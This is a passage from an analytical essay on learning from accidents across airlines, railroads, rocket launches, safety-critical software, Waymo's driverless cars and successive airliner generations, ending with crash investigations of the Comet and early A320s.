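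Airlines with few types of aircraft learned from the variety of their own mishaps, but the big carriers with many types did not. Haunschild and Sullivan thought this was because large, complicated companies have trouble absorbing complicated information. A lesson about one type of aircraft may also be less useful to a company that flies six others, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

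### Railroads and rockets

Companies also learn from each other, though not reliably. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and investigators found that Air France had still not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) compares the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 to study when companies look beyond their own experience. Railroads benefited more from their own experience when their accident rates were near the levels they aspired to, and more from other railroads' accidents when their rates were far from those levels.

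Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours*, list four ways railroads learn from failures. A railroad can analyse its own accidents, copy what other railroads did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow new regulations based on patterns across the industry. Regulations can make every railroad safer at the same time, in which case a comparison between railroads would miss the improvement. Controlling for calendar time can therefore also remove some of the learning from the results.

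Rocket launches are useful to study because failures are fairly common and hard to hide. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn* (2010) compares what launch organisations learned from failures and from successes. According to the summary in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed over 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai found little sign that organisations learned from success.

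*Take Your Time* (Desai and Madsen, 2022) extended the launch records to 2017 and found that organisations generally learned more when they launched in quicker succession. However, a slower pace was better for novel activities, complex activities, and launches after a recent failure. These results address the question of speed more directly than any of the other curves. They suggest that repeating a familiar task quickly helps organisations learn, while hurrying through an unfamiliar one hinders learning. But the study measures the time between launches, not between designs, and an organisation can launch the same rocket frequently for years.

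### Learning found in random numbers

Several of these results may be partly a statistical illusion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports a test of the usual method, which relates the chance of failure to the numbers of past successes and failures. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of random outcomes with a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. In most of these sets, the usual method still indicated statistically significant learning from failure.

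To see why, imagine a rocket that fails at random, and happens to fail on its fourth and tenth launches. Launches 1 to 4 all have no previous failures, and launches 5 to 10 all have one. In each group the failure comes last, after the most successes, because any launch after it belongs to the next group. So when the method compares launches with the same number of past failures, more successes always seem to make failure more likely. But the true chance of failure hasn't changed, so the method offsets this apparent increase by estimating that each past failure made the rocket safer.

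This is uncomfortably close to what Madsen and Desai reported about launches. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists their study among papers with similar methods, along with Haunschild and Sullivan's on airlines and Dahlin and Baum's on railroads. It doesn't claim to refute any of them, since each study differs in ways that might reduce the problem. The airline study is probably less vulnerable than the launch study because it counts events over three years instead of the company's whole history, which resembles the paper's recommended remedy, and because its main finding is about the variety of causes. A simple plot of the accident rate against total experience also avoids this particular illusion because it doesn't separate failures from successes.

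The researchers then tried both methods on more than 111,000 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. With the usual method, applied to hospitals that had started in 1989 or later, past deaths seemed to make later patients safer, but the effect was only half as large as the one the method produced from random data for the same hospitals. With the improved method, after a death, the next patient at that hospital was about two-thirds more likely to die within a day, though the estimate is very uncertain. Perhaps some hospitals went through bad periods that affected several patients in a row.

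Surgeons may still learn from deaths. The improved method includes at most ten earlier operations, and operations at a hospital were about nine days apart on average, so it covers roughly three months. A hospital that takes a year to investigate a death and change its practice would show no learning in such a test. Researchers need a longer window to detect slower learning, but then more of the other causes of improvement can affect the results.

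Researchers who observe organisations directly also tend to find less learning than the curves suggest. The paper quotes Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. When blame is that likely, employees have good reason not to report failures.

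### How quickly people forget

Organisations may lose what they have learned as people retire and managers turn their attention to other things. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, launch organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At a constant rate of loss, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone after about six years, and half the knowledge from a success after about eight months. These figures depend on the method that finds learning even in random numbers, so they may be far from the true values.

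Haunschild and Sullivan got the best fit for airlines by giving full weight to events from the previous year, two-thirds to those from two years earlier, one-third to those from three years earlier, and none to older events. This would mean much faster forgetting than in the launch industry, where over 60% of a lesson from failure would remain after four years. But other weightings gave much the same results, so the airline data are weak evidence of the exact speed of forgetting.

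NASA's history shows how an organisation can forget even a notorious failure. After the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, it hired more safety staff and raised their status. University of Texas at Austin's *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) argues that deadlines gradually regained importance and that managers came to accept potential problems as normal. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of the shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded and there was little investigation, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Early the next year, insulation that broke off in the same way led to the loss of *Columbia* and its crew of seven.

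A slow pace can also be dangerous, partly because people forget what they learned. If a team launches a rocket once every three years, many of its members may have left by the next launch. This may help explain why Desai and Madsen found that launching in quicker succession usually improved learning. Physical changes last better than habits, since a redesigned seal stays in the valve until somebody designs a new valve, even if nobody remembers why the seal is there.

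### When the technology is replaced

Learning curves rarely separate the effects of learning from those of better equipment. At airlines with many types of aircraft, the rate of accidents and incidents fell as the whole industry accumulated miles. Haunschild and Sullivan suggested that these airlines learned from outside, but noted that the industry's accumulated miles also reflect general technical progress and changes in regulation. An airline that bought newer, safer aircraft would seem to have learned, even if its staff behaved as before.

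None of these studies measures carry-over. Comparisons between generations of aircraft come closer. But the power-law curve can at least show what to expect. Suppose that each version of a technology gets X units of use before the next replaces it, and that a share c of all useful experience carries over each time. If one version starts with E units of useful experience, the next starts with c × (E + X). Eventually each replacement destroys as much experience as the last version added, and every version starts with

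E = cX / (1 − c)

From then on, the accident rate stops falling from one version to the next, however long the industry continues.

Each version starts with X units of experience if half carries over, and with 9X if 90% carries over. With b = 0.32, as in the earlier example, this ninefold difference roughly halves the accident rate at the start of each version. Releasing new versions twice as often halves X, which raises the rate by about 25% if the same percentage carries over.

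Carry-over probably wouldn't stay the same, however, because more frequent changes tend to be smaller. Suppose engineers split one big change, with a carry-over of 50%, into ten small ones with a carry-over of 93% each. Together, the small changes still destroy about half of the old experience. The average accident rate hardly changes in this model, but the rate rises by only about 2% just after each small change, compared with 25% just after the big one.

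The model assumes that people learn from every failure immediately. If feedback takes a long time, more of the technology will have been replaced before anyone can use a lesson, and less of the lesson will still apply.

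## How much experience a new version needs before its safety is known

A learning curve describes how an accident rate falls with use. But people have to estimate a new version's rate from its accidents, and a safe new version has hardly any.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a new version has the same small chance p of a serious failure, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of n uses without a failure is then

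(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If p were large, a long run without failures would be a strange piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, so after n uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that

p < 3/n

By the rule of three, a surgeon whose first 300 operations with a new device go well can be fairly sure that it fails less than once in 100 operations, but not that it fails less than once in 1,000.

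For airliners the numbers are much larger. Suppose a regulator wants to show that a new generation has fewer than 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, close to the lowest rates in the industry's statistics. Airlines would have to make 3/0.04 = 75 million flights without a fatal accident. The newest generation made roughly 21 million flights in 2025, so at that rate this would take about 3.6 years. A single type that makes half a million flights a year would need 150 years, far longer than any airliner has stayed in production.

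Even these figures are optimistic. If the true rate were exactly 0.04, the aircraft would have only a 5% chance of completing 75 million flights without a fatal accident. It would have to be about 13 times safer than the test requires to have an 80% chance of passing. A single accident also lengthens the test to about 119 million flights, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

The rule of three assumes that the version and the way people use it stay the same. A clean record on flights between big airports is weak evidence about landings on mountain airstrips. The rule also assumes that failures are independent, which excludes common-cause failures. If all the aircraft rely on the same satellite signal, and a certain fault in it would disable them all at once, then 3.6 years without that fault count as only 3.6 years of experience, however many aircraft were flying. The rule would show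 only that the fault occurs less often than about once every 14 months.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Some software has to meet much stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

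Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

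Engineers could instead record how the gaps between failures lengthen as they fix bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a small program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% by the sixth bug. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took almost 12 times as much testing. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them prevents fewer failures.

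Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody, so if one team gets an input wrong, another team is more likely to get it wrong too. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about as long as testing the whole system.

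Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote relies on good engineering practice and sets no numerical limit for software errors, because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. *Design for Validation* quotes a senior British aviation official admitting that the authorities could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which they had certified anyway. Under British nuclear guidelines, which were more cautious, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and so had to provide other safety mechanisms as well. Engineers can test for that failure rate, which takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

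Butler and Finelli predicted that disasters would become more frequent unless engineers greatly changed how they designed and verified such software. But the accident rate in commercial aviation fell. Software can be extremely safe even if nobody can prove it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini allowed for this, but thought engineers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

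### Driverless cars in 2026

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how many miles a self-driving fleet would have to drive for a comparison with each rate at 95% confidence.

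| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it really is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

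A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The project's successor, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had reported just over 220 million by the end of March, so it must have passed 275 million in July.

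Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same cities (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes in a study of 50 million miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object that a comparison with the average car, which may be old, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. That would weaken the case for the driving software, though passengers and pedestrians benefit either way.

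At the human rate of 2013, one would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death in federal data for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo's software may not have been at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million.

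### Whether the miles still count after an update

The RAND calculation holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini stressed in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo pools several years of driving as the record of a single "Waymo Driver", although its engineers kept changing the software. If each new version had to start from zero, driving 275 million miles without a death would take more than 16 months at Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter. The insurers' study covers 2021 to 2024 and came out in July 2026, when its newest driving data was already over 18 months old.

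Waymo says it uses its safety case, not mileage, to judge whether a version is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo describes the crash data as "retrospective validation". Kalra and Paddock also recommended supplementing road tests with simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. If such work shows that an update leaves the car at least as safe as before, the miles driven before the update still count as evidence about its safety.

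How much the old version's miles count toward the new version's safety depends on how sure engineers are that the update made nothing worse. Suppose those miles give 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate is below some threshold, and engineers are 90% sure of the update. Then they can be roughly 85% sure that the new version's failure rate is below the threshold too. The remaining 15% matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

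A company might justify the 90% by its history of good updates. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked n times out of n, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good updates would give 92%, and a hundred would give 99%. Frequent updates help here because they provide more evidence about how well the company makes changes. But the company has to know which updates were good, and it can't know this when failures are very rare.

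Experience can show fairly quickly whether a new version has made common failures more frequent. At Waymo's current rates, a doubling of injury crashes after an update would probably be clear within about a month. A doubling of serious crashes would take around three and a half years to show up, although the doubled rate would still be only about a tenth of the human rate. Minor collisions are more frequent than injury crashes. Infobae counts 797 reported crashes in six months, using a definition that includes any contact with a person, vehicle or property. Minor collisions can help predict serious crashes if the same faults cause both, but an update could reduce scrapes in car parks while making the car less safe at high speed.

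Changes in use cause a similar problem even if the software stays the same. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones, although federal data showed no crashes in such zones in Phoenix. Tens of millions of miles on city streets couldn't have settled whether the cars were safe on freeways.

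### One long-lived version or ten short-lived ones

Suppose that people will use a technology five million times, and can either keep one version throughout or replace it every half a million uses. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses the exponential curve that Duffey and Saull fitted to accidents, with a rate that starts at 10 accidents per million uses and falls towards 1, and k = 1 per million uses. The average rate of a version over its first N million uses is

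1 + 9 × (1 − e^(−N)) / N

The long-lived version lasts five million uses and averages about 2.8 accidents per million uses. A version that lasts half a million uses averages about 8.1. If no learning carries over from one version to the next, ten short-lived versions have about 40 accidents in total, compared with about 14 for the long-lived one over the same number of uses.

This comparison is unfair to the short-lived versions, since engineers usually replace a design to improve it. Suppose each new version lowers the whole curve, including the floor, by a fixed percentage. With a 10% reduction per version, the quick path has about 26 accidents. At 28% it has as many as the slow path, and at 40% it has only about 10. Nine successive reductions of 28% would be hard to achieve, because they would make the tenth design about 19 times safer than the first. But if engineers manage it, the quick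 path is much safer from then on. Its last version averages about 0.4 accidents per million uses, while the long-lived version is still slightly above 1.

Carry-over makes the quick path much easier to justify. If a share of all useful experience survives each replacement, the results are as follows.

| Carry-over | Average rate on the quick path if designs don't improve | Gain per version needed to tie |
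|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 28% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 20% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 5% |
| 100% | 2.8 | none |

Keeping half of the experience with each new version helps less than one might expect, because a lesson from the first version has been halved nine times by the last. If 90% is kept, modest improvements are enough. Frequent changes tend to be small, so a quick path with high carry-over is realistic for some technologies.

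The model also assumes that people learn from accidents immediately. If lessons instead take half a million uses to take effect, the average for the long-lived version rises from 2.8 to 3.7. Without carry-over, the average for the short-lived versions rises to 10, the starting rate, because people withdraw each version just as its first lessons take effect.

Common-cause failure could also change the result. If every user gets each new version at once, this risk arises ten times on the quick path and only once on the slow path, though a company can reduce it by giving each update to a few users first.

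Even where the quick path is safer, engineers may not be able to tell from accident counts in time for it to matter. In the model without carry-over, the first short-lived version has about four accidents, and a second version that is 28% safer has about three. Chance alone often produces a bigger difference than that, so the number of accidents could easily rise after a real improvement.

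## Accident statistics of new aircraft generations

In the model without carry-over, short-lived versions needed a 28% gain per version to match a single long-lived one. Each new generation of jet airliners seems to have gained far more. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their cockpits and controls. The table gives the last ten-year average for each.

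| Generation | In service from | New technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Years averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 | 2.45 | about 1972–81 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, early 737s and 747s | 1.11 | about 1999–2008 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | Boeing 757 and 767, later 737s, MD-11 | 0.14 | 2016–25 |
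| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | Airbus A320 and A330, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 | 2016–25 |

Accident rates fell by 55%, 87% and 71% with successive generations. The kinds of accident that became rarer suggest that new technology contributed. Third-generation displays and terrain warnings help pilots who have lost track of where they are, and crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in that generation than in the second. In fourth-generation aircraft, fly-by-wire computers pass on the pilot's commands and can keep the aircraft from stalling or rolling too far, and loss of control in flight was 91% less frequent than in the third generation. Better training and regulation alone would probably not have produced gains that match the new equipment so closely.

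These statistics are the strongest evidence that large technical changes can make a technology safer, but they are much weaker evidence about frequent changes. The generations began 12, 16 and 8 years apart, and Airbus has not counted a new one since 1988. Even the shortest interval is longer than the 68 months the invented airline industry took to replace its valve seals. The A320 is a partial exception, because Airbus had to design it when airlines had flown the third generation for only a few years. Its designers can't have learned much from third-generation accidents, but loss of control was a familiar problem from every earlier jet.

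### Different decades and different airlines

The first generation's last rate is about 60 times the fourth's, but this compares the 1970s with the past decade. Airbus acknowledges that airlines have also trained crews better since then and that regulators have become more effective. Comparing generations over the same years is fairer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015* gives rates for 2006–15 of 1.70 for the second generation, 0.20 for the third and 0.10 for the fourth. The fourth generation had half the third generation's rate in that decade and less than a third of its rate in the next.

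Even within the same decade, different airlines fly different generations. The second generation's rate rose from 1.11 to 1.70 between about 2008 and 2015, although its designs were decades old. Some of the rise could be chance, since those jets made only about 270,000 flights in 2015, and some probably reflects which airlines still flew them. The insurer Allianz found in 2014 that second-generation jets made up over half of the African fleet it analysed, and that safety and training standards in parts of Africa were like those of the US or Europe 50 years earlier.

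Old jets also tend to end up carrying freight, which is riskier than carrying passengers. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001), cargo, charter, ferry, test and training flights together had 5.82 serious accidents per million departures in the 1990s, against 0.71 for scheduled passenger flights. That eightfold difference is larger than the one between third- and fourth-generation jets.

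Newer jets have not always been safer. Boeing grouped the first wide-body jets, such as the early 747 and the DC-10, separately. In the 1990s this group had 4.8 accidents of all kinds per million departures, compared with 2.7 for the older, smaller jets of the 1960s. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 3.41 aircraft lost per million departures for the MD-11, which entered service in 1990, compared with 1.25 for the 727, which entered service in 1964. Many MD-11s have flown as freighters, so the design may not account for all of the difference.

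Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines first flew in 2017, in the third generation. This is reasonable under Airbus's technical definition, because the MAX lacks full fly-by-wire controls. Counting the two MAX crashes in the fourth generation would raise its fatal accident rate over the past decade only from 0.04, or about six accidents, to roughly 0.05. Both manufacturers' statistics leave out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Including it would add only about 0.005 to the fourth generation's average.

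### The first years of service

Airbus now starts each generation's accident rate curve in the tenth year of service. The fourth generation's first point, for 1997, averages the rates of the ten years up to then, so it doesn't show whether the A320 had a bad first year. In the edition with data up to 2015, Airbus started the curves at entry into service and drew them as dotted lines until a generation was making a million flights a year. It attributed the high early values in its yearly accident curve to the small number of flights.

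Boeing used to publish a chart that plotted hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair) and fatal accidents per million departures against the years since each group of jets was introduced. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2005), the vertical scale went up to 60. A user who posted a chart from Allianz's 2014 study on Aviation Stack Exchange (2018) noticed that the newest group began with a higher rate than every earlier group except the first, and took one to two years to fall below them. It then stayed under two accidents per million departures. This is weak evidence, because it is an anonymous user's reading of a chart and, as other users pointed out, the early points represented few flights.

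By then, Boeing had dropped its chart and stopped sorting aircraft into generations. Boeing explained in the 2007 edition of its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* that the chart had become misleading because many other factors had contributed to the curves. The objection is sound, although Boeing had an interest in making it, since its best-selling jet belonged to the older generation in Airbus's scheme.

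Suppose a new type begins with 25 aircraft, each making 1,500 flights a year, and older jets have two accidents per million flights. If the new type is exactly as safe as the older jets, it has about a 7% chance of at least one accident in its first year. A single accident would give it a rate of 27 per million, over 13 times that of the older jets. With no accidents, its rate would be zero, but neither rate is much evidence of how safe the aircraft is. Rates can be just as unreliable at the end of a generation's life. First-generation jets made only 671 flights in 2015, so one accident would have meant a rate of almost 1,500 per million.

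Real early accident counts are small too. By the end of 2000, when the A320 family had been in service for about 13 years, Boeing had counted seven hull losses for the A320 family and none for the A330, A340 or 777, the other fourth-generation jets of the time. With only seven accidents, the underlying risk could easily have been half or twice the observed rate, and the rate for any single year is far less certain.

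Chance can make an accident curve jagged, but it can't make new aircraft start out worse on average, because types with no accidents balance the unlucky ones. So it helps to look at many introductions together. Boeing's 2026 figures include eight types that entered service from 2007 onwards: the A380, 787, 747-8, A350, A220, A320neo, 737 MAX and A330neo. By the end of 2025 they had four hull losses between them, not counting the 787 that crashed in June. The 737 MAX had two, and the A350 and A320neo had one each, both in runway collisions.

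The 737 MAX had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737s. The MAX's rate is based on two accidents, which are too few to prove from the count alone that it was more dangerous. Both happened within its first two years, so its rate in that period was higher than its lifetime rate. Investigators connected both accidents to the same flight-control software, which is much better evidence of a real problem than the rate.

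### Light aircraft with electronic displays

A cleaner comparison would use old and new technology in otherwise similar aircraft, in the same years. Light aircraft provided one in the early 2000s, when manufacturers replaced dials with electronic displays, or "glass cockpits", within a few years. By 2006, 92% of newly delivered piston aircraft had them. The NTSB's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) compared 5,516 single-engine aircraft with displays to 2,848 of the same makes and models with dials, all built between 2002 and 2006.

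The researchers wanted to test whether the displays had made flying safer. Plane & Pilot reports the combined rates for 2006 and 2007:

| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Displays | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The total accident rates were nearly equal, but aircraft with displays had fatal accidents 2.4 times as often as those without. *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* reverses the two totals, but the difference between them is so small that this hardly matters. It also gives a rate of 6.47 for all private fixed-wing flying in 2007, so both groups had lower rates than the fleet as a whole.

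Much of the difference in deaths may come from how people used the aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), flying schools favoured aircraft with dials and used them for many short flights. Accidents in these aircraft tended to happen at low speed during take-off or landing, and people usually survived. Owners of aircraft with displays made longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments, when accidents are more likely to be fatal.

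But this may not explain the whole gap. Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* reports that aircraft with displays and aircraft with dials had equally low fatal accident rates on instructional flights, but that the rate was higher with displays on personal and business flights. It was also higher with displays both by day and by night, and in both good and bad weather. Within each of these categories, owners may still have made longer trips with displays. The pilots' backgrounds make the gap harder to explain, because those who had accidents with displays were generally older, better qualified and more experienced than those who had accidents with dials.

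The NTSB warned that the fatal accident rates are uncertain. The whole study, from 2002 to 2008, included 62 fatal accidents, and the rates per hour are based on only two of those years and on incomplete estimates of the hours flown. It is reasonable to conclude that the displays had not yet brought the expected improvement, but not that they had more than doubled the danger.

Collisions with terrain were the only type of accident whose share differed significantly, making up 16% of accidents with displays and 8% with dials. This is odd, since similar technology had apparently helped airliners avoid the ground. One possible explanation is training. Airline pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft they command, whereas light-aircraft pilots needed no such training, and the FAA's written tests didn't cover electronic displays. The NTSB thought that knowledge of one make of display was unlikely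 to transfer to another. An experienced pilot who changed cockpits could therefore have to learn the displays from scratch.

Feedback was also poor. The NTSB found several malfunctions that nobody had to report to the FAA, and manufacturers could change how a display worked through a software update after a pilot had learned to use it. The NTSB recommended better reporting and training specific to each display. Both proposals are sensible, although the accident comparison didn't test whether pilots with such training did better.

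Later research did not settle whether glass panels are safer than analog ones. *Report compares glass analog panel safety*, from the pilots' association AOPA, describes an analysis by its Air Safety Institute of accidents from 2001 to 2010. The institute had no flight hours for individual models, so it used another measure of exposure. Most accidents happened in daylight and good weather, when glass displays help least, and nobody could count the pilots whom the displays had kept out of bad weather.

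### How much of an early spike is real

The early spike in the accident rate was probably mostly real for the first jets. Airbus attributes the high rates of the 1960s to more accidents as well as fewer flights, and chance can't easily explain that many accidents. Recent airliners show little sign of a general spike, though an individual type can have a serious fault, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. For the generations in between, small numbers explain most of the dramatic early peaks, but probably not a tendency for every generation to start with a high rate, if there was one.

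Weaker operators are a poor explanation for a high accident rate when a new generation is introduced. Airlines with lower safety standards tend to fly older jets, which should make a new generation look safer than it is. Rapid growth doesn't necessarily raise the accident rate either. Fourth-generation flights rose from about 14 million in 2015 to 21 million in 2025, while the ten-year average rate fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Growth is more worrying in a type's first years, when most of its pilots and mechanics are new to it. Accidents caused by their inexperience are a harm of the technological change, even if nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

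The harm also depends on how many people fly on the new type in its early years. If the hypothetical new type were ten times as dangerous as the older jets in its first year, with 20 accidents per million flights, its 37,500 flights would produce less than one accident on average. If airlines had instead moved all of today's 35 million annual flights to it at once, that rate would mean about two accidents a day until somebody found the cause or grounded the fleet. Airlines can't switch that fast, because manufacturers take years to build the aircraft. Fourth-generation aircraft made only 59% of flights in 2025, 37 years after the A320 entered service.

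## What crash investigations show about new aircraft and cockpit automation

Investigators can learn a lot from one or two accidents about how a new technology fails, as they did with the 737 MAX, but very little about how often it fails. In several of the best-known cases, people already knew part of the lesson before most of the victims died.

### How one crash changes other aircraft

Under the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that built and registered the aircraft can send representatives. Investigators aim to prevent further accidents and leave blame to the courts. They rely heavily on two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound, and usually publish preliminary facts within about a month. After a Boeing 787 crashed in India in June 2025, investigators reported in July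 that the fuel switches of both engines had moved to "cutoff" just after take-off, but did not explain why.

A finding affects other aircraft through either a manufacturer's service bulletin, which airlines may be free to ignore, or a regulator's airworthiness directive, which they must obey.

People in aviation also report mistakes that did no harm. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and controllers since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. These reports are useful for finding problems that could lead to accidents, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

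### Metal fatigue in the Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew much higher than propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure, and each flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers didn't know the cause, so they made dozens of changes to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

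This time the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate. Engineers at Farnborough put a whole fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. It burst in June, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because repeated stretching had cracked the metal. De Havilland had anticipated this danger and tested a section of cabin before the crashes, and it had lasted about 18,000 cycles. But its engineers had first overloaded that section to prove its strength, which inadvertently made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service, so the test overstated how long those cabins would last.

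Boeing's jet prototype first flew in July 1954, within weeks of the Comet tank test, but the 707 didn't carry passengers until October 1958, so its designers had four years to absorb the findings. Much of what investigators learned applied to other pressurised jets, because they all stretch in the same way. Manufacturers went on to test whole airframes for fatigue and to design structures that could survive a crack. The Comet had carried no recorders, and David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the case, later developed a cockpit voice recorder.

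### Three early A320 crashes

The Airbus A320 entered service in April 1988 and had three fatal crashes in less than four years. In each, the crew seem to have expected the automation to do something it wasn't set to do.

At an air show at Habsheim in June 1988, an Air France crew flew low and slowly over the runway with passengers on board and hit the trees beyond it, killing three people. Investigators blamed the low height and speed and the late use of power, although the captain disputed their account. The computers could keep the aircraft from stalling, but they could not make it climb without thrust, and the function that adds thrust automatically did not operate below 100 feet.

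In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. The crew had left the automation in a descent mode that keeps the engines at idle, and they noticed too late that the plane was losing speed. In another mode, the same system would have added power to hold the speed.

The third crash, near Mont Sainte-Odile in France in January 1992, killed 87. Pilots could set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed, using the same knob and small display. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "33". Investigators thought the crew had most likely meant to set the angle but set the vertical speed instead, which made the descent about four times as steep. Airbus changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits. French regulators also required ground-proximity warnings, which this aircraft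 had lacked.

A clearer display would not have helped at Habsheim or Bangalore. If investigators treat such crashes as separate faults, each fix addresses one mode and leaves the others unchanged. The broader lesson, that pilots lose track of which mode the automation is in, applies to all three crashes and to other manufacturers' aircraft, but it is much harder to turn into a replacement part.

### The autopilot at Nagoya

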